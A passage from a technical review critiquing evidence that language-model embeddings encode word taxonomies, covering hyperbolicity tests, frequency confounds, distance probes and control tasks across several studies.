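Yang and colleagues also argue from the distribution of token frequencies. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, roughly following a power law with an exponent of about 1.9, and hierarchical processes can produce such distributions. *HELM* also takes the power law to imply a hierarchy among tokens. However, the distribution would be exactly the same if "dog" and "organism" exchanged their counts, so it can't show which word is above the other in a hierarchy. Yang and colleagues concede in a footnote that a power law alone does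 not identify the mechanism behind it.

Their link between the power law and hyperbolic space assumes that a token's frequency k falls with its distance r from the centre as e^(−r), and that the density of tokens at distance r goes as e^(−ζr), with ζ > 0. As printed, this gives an exponent of 1 − ζ, which is below 1 and cannot match the measured value. If the density instead grows outwards as e^(ζr), as volume in hyperbolic space does, the exponent is 1 + ζ, which matches the measured value when ζ ≈ 0.9. Either way, the argument assumes that distance from the centre encodes frequency, so it cannot show that distance encodes generality.

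"Centre" is also ambiguous, because Yang and colleagues measure length from the origin, which may be far from the middle of the cloud of vectors. The origin is arbitrary for unembeddings, since moving it does not affect the output. A category mean's distance from the centre also depends on how many words are averaged. In Gemma-2B, the mean of 50 random whitened vectors has a length of about 6.4, and the mean of 500 about 2.0. Broad categories have longer word lists, so their means would lie nearer the centre even in a shuffled vocabulary.

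Whitening can reverse the order of lengths. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, studied this in six image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. The "hierarchy" in their title is the ranking of directions by variance, not a hierarchy of "is-a" relations. In one encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, the 95 strongest of 768 directions carry 66% of the squared length before whitening and 12% after it. The whitened length therefore comes mainly from directions along which the raw vectors vary little.

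Ahnouch and Elaachak found that more unusual images tend to have longer whitened vectors. Across encoders, the rank correlation between whitened length and an image's average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours is 0.70 to 0.93, compared with −0.66 to −0.09 for raw length. Typical images therefore tend to have long raw vectors and short whitened ones. If words behave in the same way, the same list of nouns could support the centre claim on whitened vectors and contradict it on raw ones, and typicality rather than generality would explain both results. This is a conjecture, because their experiments cover images and captions, not the vocabulary of a language model.

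### What the four-point test gives for random points

Hyperbolic space attracts researchers because it has more room than flat space. In the flat plane, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, the circumference is 2π sinh(10), or about 69,000. If every word in a taxonomy has two children, there are 1,024 words ten levels below the root, which would be crowded on the flat circle but not on the hyperbolic one. This advantage matters most in two or three dimensions, because in a flat space with thousands of dimensions each new word can have its own perpendicular direction, as in the idealised layout of the organism tree.

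The usual evidence for hyperbolic structure is Gromov's δ, the four-point measure in which a perfect tree scores 0. Take organism, animal, bird and plant. The three ways of pairing them give these sums:

| Pairing | Sum of tree distances | Sum of straight-line distances in the idealised layout |
|---|---|---|
| organism–animal and bird–plant | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1.73 = 2.73 |
| organism–bird and animal–plant | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |
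| organism–plant and animal–bird | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

δ, half the gap between the two largest sums, is 0 for the tree distances and 0.048 for the straight-line distances, because in the layout only the squared distances match the tree. To compare spaces of different sizes, Menglin Yang and colleagues divide 2δ by the diameter, the largest distance between any two points. This gives 0.056 for the idealised layout, although the layout represents the taxonomy perfectly.

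Random points can score lower. Two vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with unit variance in d dimensions are about √(2d) apart, give or take 1. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 90.5, so all the distances are nearly equal, and so are the three sums. Once their common part is subtracted, the sums behave like three independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. The largest exceeds the middle one by 0.85 on average, so 2δ divided by the diameter is about 0.009 for a typical quadruple.

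The δ of a set is the largest value for any four of its points, so it rises with the number of points. A prompt of 50 distinct tokens has 230,300 quadruples. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest gap among that many is estimated to be about 0.05.

The estimate is higher if the points spread more in some directions than in others. It depends on the effective dimension, trace(Cov)² / trace(Cov²), which equals d when the points spread evenly in all directions.

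| Effective dimension | Approximate 2δ / diameter for 50 random points |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.13 |

These estimates are unpublished and approximate, and a simulation would be better. The published values for token embeddings, averaged over the prompts in each of four sets of arithmetic problems, are 0.06 to 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.08 to 0.10 for LLaMA-7B. Both models have 4,096 dimensions. Yang and colleagues interpret the low values as evidence of strong tree-like structure, but a structureless cloud with an effective dimension of 1,000 to 3,000 would give the same values.

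Giving the random vectors realistic lengths changes δ little, because each point's length enters all three sums once and mostly cancels. For exactly perpendicular vectors with lengths of 0.33, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.675, which span the range in Yang and colleagues' table for LLaMA3-8B, 2δ divided by the diameter is 0.023. Differences in length therefore add a little to δ, whether they come from frequency or generality.

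Yang and colleagues compare their δ values with those for a sphere (0.99), a random graph (0.62), a citation graph (0.40) and a tree (0). The sphere's value matches distances measured along the surface, since four evenly spaced points on the equator give exactly 1. It is not a suitable reference for embeddings compared by straight-line distance, because even a flat square, which has no tree structure, gives only 0.59 by that measure. They also checked the method on random graphs with known hyperbolicity and found a positive correlation. This shows that δ responds to structure in graphs, but not what value high-dimensional noise would give.

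In *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, Gilbert and Yim (2024) ask how a data set "might masquerade as almost hyperbolic" and analyse Gaussian points as one example. They prove that a low average δ does not imply slim triangles on average, although the converse holds. A triangle is slim if every point on each side lies close to one of the other two sides. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, that distance never exceeds 0.88, however large the triangle. Random points in high dimensions pass the four-point test, but their triangles are not slim. The triangles are nearly equilateral, so the midpoint of each side is about 0.43 side lengths from the other two sides.

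Random points score low because equidistant points form a tree in which every point attaches directly to one hub, with no intermediate categories. *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit* reports the same trend towards equilateral triangles in simulated point clouds. With two clusters, the triangles increasingly have two long sides and a short base, as in a tree with two branches. Topic clusters would therefore also look more tree-like as the dimension grows.

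A more informative test would check which pairing has the smallest sum. For bird, fish, flower and tree, WordNet predicts bird–fish and flower–tree. Random vectors would match that prediction a third of the time.

Comparing δ with an appropriate baseline can change the conclusion. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) measures δ for three DNA language models and for Gaussian points of the same dimension. HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 were significantly more tree-like than the Gaussian points, but NT-500M was less tree-like.

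In their atlas of hidden states, Zhichao Yang and colleagues measured more than 800,000 combinations of prompt and layer in ten models. They compared layers, model families and subject areas, and checked whether prompt length explains the differences between subject areas. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, they report a median δ/diameter of about 0.996 in the middle layers and 0.55 to 0.68 in the last layer, and they conclude that the last layer is more tree-like.

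These numbers are impossible under the stated definitions. The triangle inequality limits δ to half the diameter for any kind of distance. For straight-line distances, which they use, Ptolemy's inequality lowers the limit to 0.293 of the diameter, the value for a square. Their lowest median for this model, 0.310 at the embedding layer, is already above that. Doubling δ, as the HypLoRA group does, would raise the limit only to 0.586. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the differences between layers are hard to interpret.

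Better performance from hyperbolic training is at most indirect evidence. HypLoRA adds a small trainable correction, computed in hyperbolic space, to each layer of an existing model. Compared with the standard method, LoRA, it raised average accuracy on arithmetic problems from 71.9% to 74.2% in LLaMA3-8B and from 80.8% to 88.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.7 percentage points in LLaMA-7B. Menglin Yang and colleagues show that the correction depends on the length of its input vector in a way that LoRA's does not. A flat-space method with the same dependence might bring the same gains, and comparing the two would show whether the hyperbolic geometry matters.

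### Pairs in which frequency and generality disagree

Frequency does not rise steadily towards the root of a taxonomy. People say "dog" far more often than "canine", which is more general, or "dachshund", which is more specific. The table uses invented counts for a made-up language model in which length depends only on frequency, by the rule length = 1 − 0.1 × log₁₀(occurrences per million words).

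| Word, from general to specific | Occurrences per million | Length |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 200 | 0.77 |
| canine | 2 | 0.97 |
| dog | 150 | 0.78 |
| dachshund | 0.5 | 1.03 |

Choosing the shorter vector as the more general word is correct for every pair two or more levels apart and for two of the three parent–child pairs, failing only for canine and dog. The rank correlation between depth and length is 0.8. This model contains no information about generality, yet more general words would appear to lie nearer the centre, especially in distant pairs.

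A frequency-matched design tests only pairs whose two words are about equally common. If the general word still lies nearer the centre in clearly more than half of them, a difference in frequency cannot be the reason. The word counts should come from text similar to the model's training data, but most developers don't disclose that data. Liu and colleagues use the Pile, a public text collection, as a substitute, and *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* uses another, RedPajama.

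Errors in the counts weaken the matching. Suppose general words are on average ten times as common as specific ones, and 90% of the variation in measured log frequency within each group is real. If a general word and a specific word have equal measured counts, their true log frequencies will still differ by a tenth of the original gap, so the general word is about 26% more common. With hundreds of pairs, even that small difference could move the result away from 50%.

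A reversed-pair design uses only pairs in which the more general word is rarer, such as canine and dog, or organism and bird. A measure that follows frequency will get most of these pairs wrong, while one that follows generality will do as well as on other pairs. Averaging the accuracies on reversed and ordinary pairs gives 50% for any measure that depends only on which word is more common.

Reversed pairs have their own bias, because rare general words such as "canine", "ungulate" and "chordate" are often technical terms, which appear in different kinds of text from "dog". The OLMo result also complicates the comparison, because vector length may increase with frequency over the range that contains most nouns. A safer test would first estimate how vector length varies with frequency among unrelated words, and then check whether general words have shorter vectors than expected for their frequency.

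Even a positive result on frequency-matched pairs would not prove that the model has learned a taxonomy. In the seven-word tree, co-occurrence alone put the general words slightly nearer the middle, and matching would not remove that effect.

### Judging which of two concepts is more general

A recent result shows why the frequency baseline is needed. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (Kim and Joe, 2026) studies models that turn a phrase into a vector for use in search. These models are trained with Matryoshka representation learning, which makes the first 64 or 128 numbers of a vector work as a coarser version of the whole. Kim and Joe found that these prefixes match the broad divisions of a taxonomy better than equally many numbers chosen at random or taken from the end of the vector.

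They also report a measure that needs no training and uses the raw prefixes to predict which of two concepts is more general. It is right for 69.1% of parent–child pairs and 91.3% of pairs two or more levels apart. They give no formula for it, so other researchers cannot check whether it depends on the lengths of the vectors.

Kim and Joe do not control for frequency. Their two comparisons change which numbers go into the prefix, so they show that the order of the numbers matters, but a prefix could encode frequency as well as generality. The measure's 50.0% score on siblings, which are equally general, does not rule out frequency, because neither sibling is the right answer and a rule that always chose the more common one would also score 50%. The increase from 69.1% to 91.3% with distance does not rule it out either, because the frequency-only model above shows the same pattern.

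The simplest frequency baseline always picks the more common concept in a pair as the more general one. Its score is the share of pairs in which the parent is more common than the child. Frequency alone could account for the published scores only if that share were at least 69.1% for parent–child pairs and 91.3% for distant pairs, but neither share is known. For multi-word names, the baseline should also account for name length, since the names of broad fields, such as "Mathematics", tend to have fewer words than those of their subfields.

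The overall score cannot separate the two explanations. Suppose the parent is the more common concept in 70% of pairs (ordinary pairs) and the child is more common in the other 30% (reversed pairs). A measure of generality that ignored frequency could score 69% on both kinds. A measure that mostly followed frequency could score 95% on ordinary pairs and 9% on reversed ones, which also gives 69% overall.

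The 91.3% may also depend on only a few concepts. Kim and Joe's Wikipedia taxonomy has 8,033 concepts, with 33 at the first level below the root, 875 at the second and 7,124 at the third. If the pairs come from this taxonomy, the general member of any pair two or more levels apart must be the root or one of the 33. A measure could then score well by ranking 34 very broad names as general, and the thousands of pairs that share those names are not independent tests.

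## When a probe recovers the hypernym tree, how much did the probe supply?

Researchers train a distance probe to reproduce the taxonomy's tree distances and then score it on how well it reproduces them, so some of the tree in its output may come from this training and not from the language model. Cosines, vector lengths and four-point tests, by contrast, use the taxonomy only in the final comparison.

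### How a distance probe works

For two words with vectors x and y, the probe's prediction is:

predicted distance(x, y) = |B(x − y)|²

The matrix B has p rows and d columns, where d is the number of dimensions in the model's vectors. Training changes only B, not the language model. In work on grammar, where the tree links the words of one sentence, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) sets p to 64, following Hewitt and Manning. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) allows any p up to d.

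The words organism, animal, bird and fish show why the formula uses squared distance. Animal is one link from each of the other three, which are two links from one another. If straight-line distance equalled the number of links, animal would have to be the midpoint between organism and bird and also between organism and fish, so bird and fish would be in the same place.

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) prove that squared distance avoids this problem, because any tree with N words fits exactly into N − 1 dimensions. Their proof uses the same idealised layout as the organism tree, with the top word at the origin and each link an arrow of length 1 perpendicular to all the others. Two words m links apart are separated by m perpendicular steps, so their squared distance is m.

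Coenen and colleagues add that random arrows work nearly as well in high dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, two words four links apart in the tree would have a squared distance of 4, give or take about 0.1.

### Random vectors can fit any tree

The layout exists for every tree, whatever a model has learned. This is a problem for probing because the probe's linear map B can move almost any set of vectors into that layout.

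Suppose that a made-up model gives the four words the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The squared distance between any two of them is 2, so the vectors contain no trace of a tree. Now take this B, whose columns belong to organism, animal, bird and fish in that order:

| | organism | animal | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
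| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is the position to which B maps the word. Organism is at (0, 0, 0), animal at (1, 0, 0), bird at (1, 1, 0) and fish at (1, 0, 1). All six squared distances now equal the tree distances. For example, bird − fish is (0, 1, −1), which has squared length 2.

Swapping the columns for animal and bird gives an equally perfect fit to a false taxonomy, in which bird is directly linked to organism, animal and fish.

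| Pair | Original vectors | After B | After B with the two columns exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| organism–animal | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| organism–bird | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| organism–fish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| animal–bird | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| animal–fish | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| bird–fish | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Four words can form 16 different trees, and for each one some B has zero error. (Exchanging organism and fish would change none of the distances, so even a perfect distance probe cannot show which word is at the top.)

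The same argument covers larger vocabularies. If N vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a matrix can send each one to any position, including its place in the tree layout. Random vectors are linearly independent with probability 1 when N is at most d. The probe can also fit d + 1 words, because it uses only differences between vectors.

In a model with 2,048 dimensions, like Gemma-2B, an unrestricted probe can fit the tree distances between up to 2,049 words exactly. That many words form 2,098,176 pairs, and the predicted distances depend on the probe's matrix B only through BᵀB, a symmetric matrix with the same number of free entries. The probe can therefore reach zero training error on the real taxonomy, on a scrambled one that puts "dachshund" under "furniture", and with random vectors in place of the model's, so a perfect training score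 is uninformative.

The problem also affects plots. Orhan and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-dimensional projection of 607 mammal words, a mix of training and test words, from Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 dimensions. If they fitted this probe to the mammals alone, it had fewer training words than dimensions, so some B could put each training word anywhere on the page. In that case, the good arrangement of those words is no evidence about Pythia. Their numerical scores use only test words.

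An experiment without any language model shows how much a taxonomy's own links can supply. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) placed 82,115 WordNet nouns at random points in space, with all their time coordinates set to 0. It then shifted the time coordinates until every hyponym came late enough after its hypernym for a light signal to travel between them. This gave about 90% of the words the right chain of hypernyms, and after a repair step the three-dimensional layout reproduced the taxonomy perfectly. Anabalón and colleagues see this as a sign that hierarchical meaning is itself geometric, but their algorithm took the "is-a" pairs as input. The algorithm is also much more flexible than a linear probe, since it adjusts every word separately.

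### Limiting the size of B

Researchers often restrict B to few rows. A tree with N words needs N − 1 dimensions for an exact fit, so a 64-row probe can fit at most 65 words exactly. But Orhan and colleagues describe their score as a rank correlation, which does not require an exact fit.

A category that divides ten ways at each of three levels has 1,000 words at the bottom, and any two of them are 2, 4 or 6 links apart. The exact layout has 1,110 arrows, one for each link, and 110 of them belong to the two upper levels. If the probe matrix B drops all the arrows of the bottom level, the squared distances become 0, 2 and 4. The pairs keep their order, so the rank correlation is still 1. A probe with 110 rows could therefore achieve a perfect rank correlation on 1,000 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Orhan and colleagues use 200 rows, which wouldn't prevent this.

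But their full data set has 35,352 nouns, far more than the number of dimensions in any of their models. Random vectors cannot in general fit a tree of that size exactly.

### Holding out pairs, words and branches

A probe's score on data that it did not see in training is more informative, but it matters what the researchers held out.

Holding out pairs is the weakest option. In the example with 1,000 bottom words, each word belongs to 999 pairs. If a fifth of the pairs are held out of training, about 800 distances remain for each word. These largely fix the word's position, which has only 110 coordinates, and the held-out distances follow from that position. A probe should therefore do well on held-out pairs even when the vectors are random. Success on such a test shows that tree distances are consistent with one another.

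Holding out words removes this problem. A new random vector has no connection with the word's place in the tree, so the expected score for random vectors is zero. But a probe can still supply much of the tree. Suppose a model groups words by topic into 100 tight, unrelated clusters. If the centres of the clusters are linearly independent, B can arrange them according to any tree, just as it can arrange 100 words. A held-out dog word would land near the other dog words, so it would get nearly the right distance to everything else. The score would be high even if the training taxonomy placed dogs under furniture instead of mammals.

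Word-specific variation would do little to prevent this. If it spreads evenly over 2,048 dimensions, a B that uses only the 100 directions of the centres removes about 95% of it. A probe with 200 rows can arrange up to 201 clusters in this way. The nouns used by Orhan and colleagues include only 187 categories with more than 100 words, many of them nested inside one another.

Related names can also leak information across the train-test split. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and share a word, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe can score better by relying on the similarity of their names.

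Holding out a whole branch of the tree is the hardest test. A probe trained on no distances involving plants cannot have memorised where flowers belong, so it can succeed only by using a feature that works the same way in different branches. That feature need not be the tree, though, since word frequency or word length could also carry over from animals to plants.

### Control tasks and selectivity

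Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring directly how much a probe can memorise. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

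Their vectors came from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger neural network did nearly as well on the nonsense task. Restricting the probe to rank 10 reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, did not consistently reduce memorisation.

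Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would make it easier for a probe to memorise tags.

Two later papers question what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which makes the task unlike anything in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the vectors come from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Researchers still use control tasks; *Designing and Contextualising Probes for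 African Languages* (2025), for example, applies one to part-of-speech tagging because a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without any information about its role in the sentence.

The method needs some adaptation for taxonomies. In tagging, many words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe can use what it memorised. In a taxonomy each word appears once, so if researchers scramble the words of WordNet and test on held-out words, any probe will score about zero, and subtracting that score will leave the real score almost unchanged. A scrambled tree is informative on the training words, where it measures how much the probe memorises.

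A better control for held-out words would keep the small categories intact and scramble the links above them, so that dogs stay together but might fall under furniture. The gap between a probe's scores on the real and scrambled taxonomies would show how much of the upper tree comes from the vectors. In the example with 100 topic clusters, the probe would do equally well on both.

Another control keeps the trained model's vectors and replaces B with a random matrix of the same shape. Coenen and colleagues ran this control on a probe that separates the senses of ambiguous words in BERT, using a classifier that picks the nearest sense. With 768 dimensions, the trained probe was right 71.3% of the time and the random one 70.7%. With 16 dimensions, the scores were 65.3% and 61.0%. The trained probe therefore added little to what was already in the vectors, except when it had to compress them.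 This control requires no fitting, so it would be easy to add to a study of WordNet.

### Learning which words are typical hypernyms

Before large language models, researchers trained classifiers to decide from two word vectors whether one word was a hypernym of the other. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined several of these methods and concluded that the classifiers learned whether a single word is a typical hypernym, not the relation between the two words. Such a classifier accepts "animal" as a hypernym of "dog" because "animal" is often a hypernym.

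For some designs this failure is unavoidable. A common one joins the two vectors end to end and gives them to a linear classifier, whose score is then a sum of one term for each word:

score(x, y) = a · x + b · y + c

It follows that

score(dog, animal) + score(chair, furniture) = score(dog, furniture) + score(chair, animal)

If the classifier accepts both true pairs by scoring them above zero, it must also accept at least one of the false pairs. A classifier that multiplies the two vectors can avoid this constraint, but it may still learn the shortcut if words like "animal" and "furniture" rarely appear as wrong answers in its training data.

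Measures taken from language models can contain the same shortcut. This may explain Kim and Joe's high score on distant pairs, where a few very broad names recur.

Distance probes are also exposed, because tree distance depends partly on each word's own depth (its number of links from the top):

tree distance(x, y) = depth(x) + depth(y) − 2 × depth of the nearest shared ancestor

Suppose that word depths have a standard deviation of 2, the depth of the shared ancestor has a standard deviation of 1, and the two words' depths and the ancestor's depth vary independently. The variance of tree distance is then 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, and the words' depths contribute 8 of the 12. A probe that measured each word's depth perfectly but had no information about branches would have a correlation of √(8/12), or 0.82, with tree distance. If its depth estimates had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true depths,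 its correlation with tree distance would still be 0.41.

B can express such a rule if it maps deeper words to longer vectors that point in unrelated directions, since |B(x − y)|² is then about |Bx|² + |By|². Word frequency could produce those differences in length. The standard deviations here are invented, and WordNet's actual values would change the result. A simple way to check is to score a probe only on pairs that all have the same two word depths, so that only the depth of the shared ancestor varies.

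### Probing 35,000 nouns

Orhan and colleagues ran the largest of these probing experiments. They chose one name for each WordNet sense, dropped many very specific senses of ambiguous words, and kept only words that occur in a collection of English audiobooks. They put about 20% of each category's nouns in the test set and reported each model's best score across its layers.

The researchers probed text models and Wav2Vec 2.0 speech models, which learn from recordings. Some of the speech models were trained on music, environmental sounds or French instead of English.

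| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 94 million parameters | Environmental sounds | 0.065 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 94 million parameters | Music | 0.070 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 94 million parameters | English speech | 0.104 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 315 million parameters | French speech | 0.126 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 315 million parameters | English speech | 0.147 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | English text | 0.118 |
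| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | English text | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Text | 0.42 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Text | 0.415 |

The scores are correlations between predicted and true distances. (The methods section describes them as rank correlations, but the table of results labels them as Pearson correlations.)

The Llama 2 probes were trained on about 28,000 words and tested on new ones, so a probe's ability to fit small vocabularies cannot explain the score of 0.42. The vectors must contain some information related to tree distance. But the score is modest, and going by the invented figures above, partial information about depth would be enough to produce it.

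The speech models show that a probe can partly recover the hypernym tree without any knowledge of meaning. The French model reaches 86% of the score of the English model of the same size and scores slightly higher than the smallest Pythia model. Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech models' scores to sound, because names like "dog" and "hunting dog" share a word. The models trained on music and environmental sounds had some exposure to speech, since about 8% of the environmental recordings contained it.

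Text models could benefit from shared word pieces in the same way. Probing an untrained text model would measure this effect, because "dog" and "hunting dog" share a piece even before training. Orhan and colleagues report an untrained baseline for a speech model but not for a text model. This control would be easy to run on Pythia, which has published checkpoints from all of its training.

Scores rise through the early layers, peak in the middle and fall towards the end. Orhan and colleagues conclude that a network needs several steps of computation to build the semantic arrangement. Some of those steps may only combine the tokens of a long name into one vector, and testing only single-token words could separate this effect from the semantic one.

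They also plotted all the nouns from Llama 2 with and without the trained probe. Without it, the plot has many small clusters and only a rough division into large categories. With it, the clusters line up with WordNet. They interpret this as evidence that the tree occupies one subspace of the model. But a probe that had arranged existing clusters according to its training targets would produce the same change, so the plots cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

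A separate test predicted each word's categories from its neighbours. The English speech model did better than a control model on 167 of the 187 large categories, with an average gain of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is better evidence that exposure to English adds information about categories, but the test measures which categories a word belongs to, not how the categories are linked. Orhan and colleagues also list as a limitation that they did not break down their results by frequency.

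The form of the input also matters for small text models. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, trained models on 10 million and 100 million words, either in ordinary spelling or as sequences of speech sounds. At both sizes, taxonomic organisation was strongest when the sounds came with markings for prosody, the rhythm and stress of speech. Comparing input formats does not by itself show how much more taxonomic organisation any of the models has than an untrained one.

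### Maps from child to parent

Sakata and colleagues give a probe much less opportunity to supply the tree. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. They compute each linear map from only eight training examples, by averaging how small changes in the child's hidden state affect the parent's hidden state inside the model, rather than by fitting the map to labels. Inverting the map turns the model's vector for "Japan" into a direction that should match the vectors of places in Japan. For each test word, they pick the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the word's vector.

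They also held out whole branches. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy.

| Domain | Average of the parent's children | Linear classifier | Sakata and colleagues' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
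| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The maps did better than the linear classifier, a support vector machine, even though the classifier was trained on part of the test data. This was necessary because it cannot predict a parent absent from its training set. A rule that always picked a typical hypernym would fail this test, since the right parent changes from child to child.

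Both baselines use the same trained vectors, so they compare ways of reading the model and don't show what a model without a taxonomy would score. Some of the accuracy may also come from association, since words like Osaka and Japan often appear together in text. Picking the parent whose vector is most similar to the child's, or running the same comparison on co-occurrence vectors, would show how much of it does. A map trained on one domain often stays relatively accurate in another, as we would expect if it mostly measured how closely two words are related.

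Several choices by Sakata and colleagues could have raised their scores. They kept only relations the model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, which for Llama 3.1 8B left 1,959 of the 4,464 most specific research topics. They also searched for the layers and map rank that gave the best average score, which would inflate the results somewhat if the search used the test examples. They computed a parent's direction by averaging over examples with that parent. If those examples include the test children, and the parent's name follows the child's name in the prompt, information about the child could leak into the parent's vector.

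Each level has its own map, so the predictions need not form a consistent taxonomy. For dolphins, the method correctly gives Cetacea as the parent but then places Cetacea under fish. Since the quiz should have removed relations that Llama got wrong, this looks like an error in the method's readout rather than in the model's knowledge.

Sakata and colleagues also changed the hidden states, for example by subtracting the direction for France from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for Germany. A change succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked in 57% to 67% of cases for four of the five domains, and in 35% for research topics. This tests the model's behaviour, but it compares only two answers, so both could remain unlikely. The changes also rarely worked for some models that the maps could read well. On examples that all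 four models got right, the maps had an accuracy of 0.80 for organisms in Qwen3 14B, but only 12% of the changes succeeded. The success rate fell sharply when they used maps from a different domain.

Their last analysis compares the shapes of the domains with persistent homology, a method that records how clusters merge and loops form as the points expand. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline without a hierarchy. But the hierarchical points are averaged directions that the researchers scaled to length 1, while the points for nouns in the text baselines are hidden states taken directly from the model. Differences in length or averaging could therefore produce much of the gap. Processing random vectors in the same way as the hierarchical ones would test this.

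### Controls in five studies

The table below covers five studies that compare a model's vectors with a taxonomy. Four used random, shuffled or untrained vectors at some point, two changed the tree or the parents, and one used co-occurrence vectors. None compared words matched for frequency. Two of the studies, by Orhan and colleagues and by Sakata and colleagues, learned linear maps, and neither repeated the analysis on a scrambled taxonomy. Because the five papers were selected, these counts can't be used to estimate how often researchers in the field run such controls.

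| Study | Random vectors or untrained model | Scrambled tree | Co-occurrence vectors | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Shuffled vocabulary. Held-out words score near 0, against near 1 in Gemma. Parent–child cosines match Gemma's on full lists but move to about −0.2 on separate samples | Random parents only. Cosines are far from 0, against near 0 for true parents | None | None |
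| Nava and Wyart | Shuffled vocabulary. Alignment with the predicted splits is well below Gemma's | Words permuted within each small tree. Alignment is below that of the true order | Vectors from real counts also beat the shuffled baselines. Vectors from the fitted curve give parent–child cosines near 0, as Gemma does | No separate control, but the co-occurrence measure divides out word frequency |
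| Orhan and colleagues | Untrained speech model, no untrained text model. Speech models trained on French or non-speech sounds score 0.04 to 0.13, against 0.12 to 0.42 for text models | None | None | None |
| Sakata and colleagues | Random vectors in the comparison of shapes only, none for accuracy | None | None | None |
| Kim and Joe | None. Their comparison uses randomly chosen coordinates of the same trained vectors | None | None | None |

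## What evidence would separate a learned taxonomy from lexical statistics?

A language model trained on text learns only from the statistics of that text, so any taxonomy in its vectors came from those statistics, whether through sentences like "a whale is a mammal" or through the words that tend to surround "whale" and "mammal". A learned taxonomy and lexical statistics therefore cannot be alternative origins of the geometry. Running the controls missing from the five studies above would settle little until researchers decide what they mean by the contrast, which they use in at least three ways.

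### Three readings of the contrast

Some researchers use "learned taxonomy" to mean that the geometry contains more than counts of which words appear near each other. Nava and Wyart argue that such counts are enough to produce hierarchical geometry. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, argue that different models share an arrangement of concepts that co-occurrence alone cannot explain. The test is to compare a model's vectors with the best vectors that counts alone can produce.

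Others use "learned taxonomy" to mean that the geometry is specific to "is-a" and does not reflect relatedness in general. "Dog" is related to "animal", "leash", "bark" and "cat", but only "animal" is its hypernym. Park and colleagues' theory makes this kind of claim, since it derives their right angles from category membership. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) also does so, claiming that embeddings encode which concepts include which others, along with their intersections and unions. The test is to compare "is-a" pairs with equally related pairs that have a different relation.

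Others want to know whether the model uses the structure when it answers a question. Sakata and colleagues claim that it does, for the directions they find in hidden states. The test is to change the structure inside the network and see whether the answers change with it.

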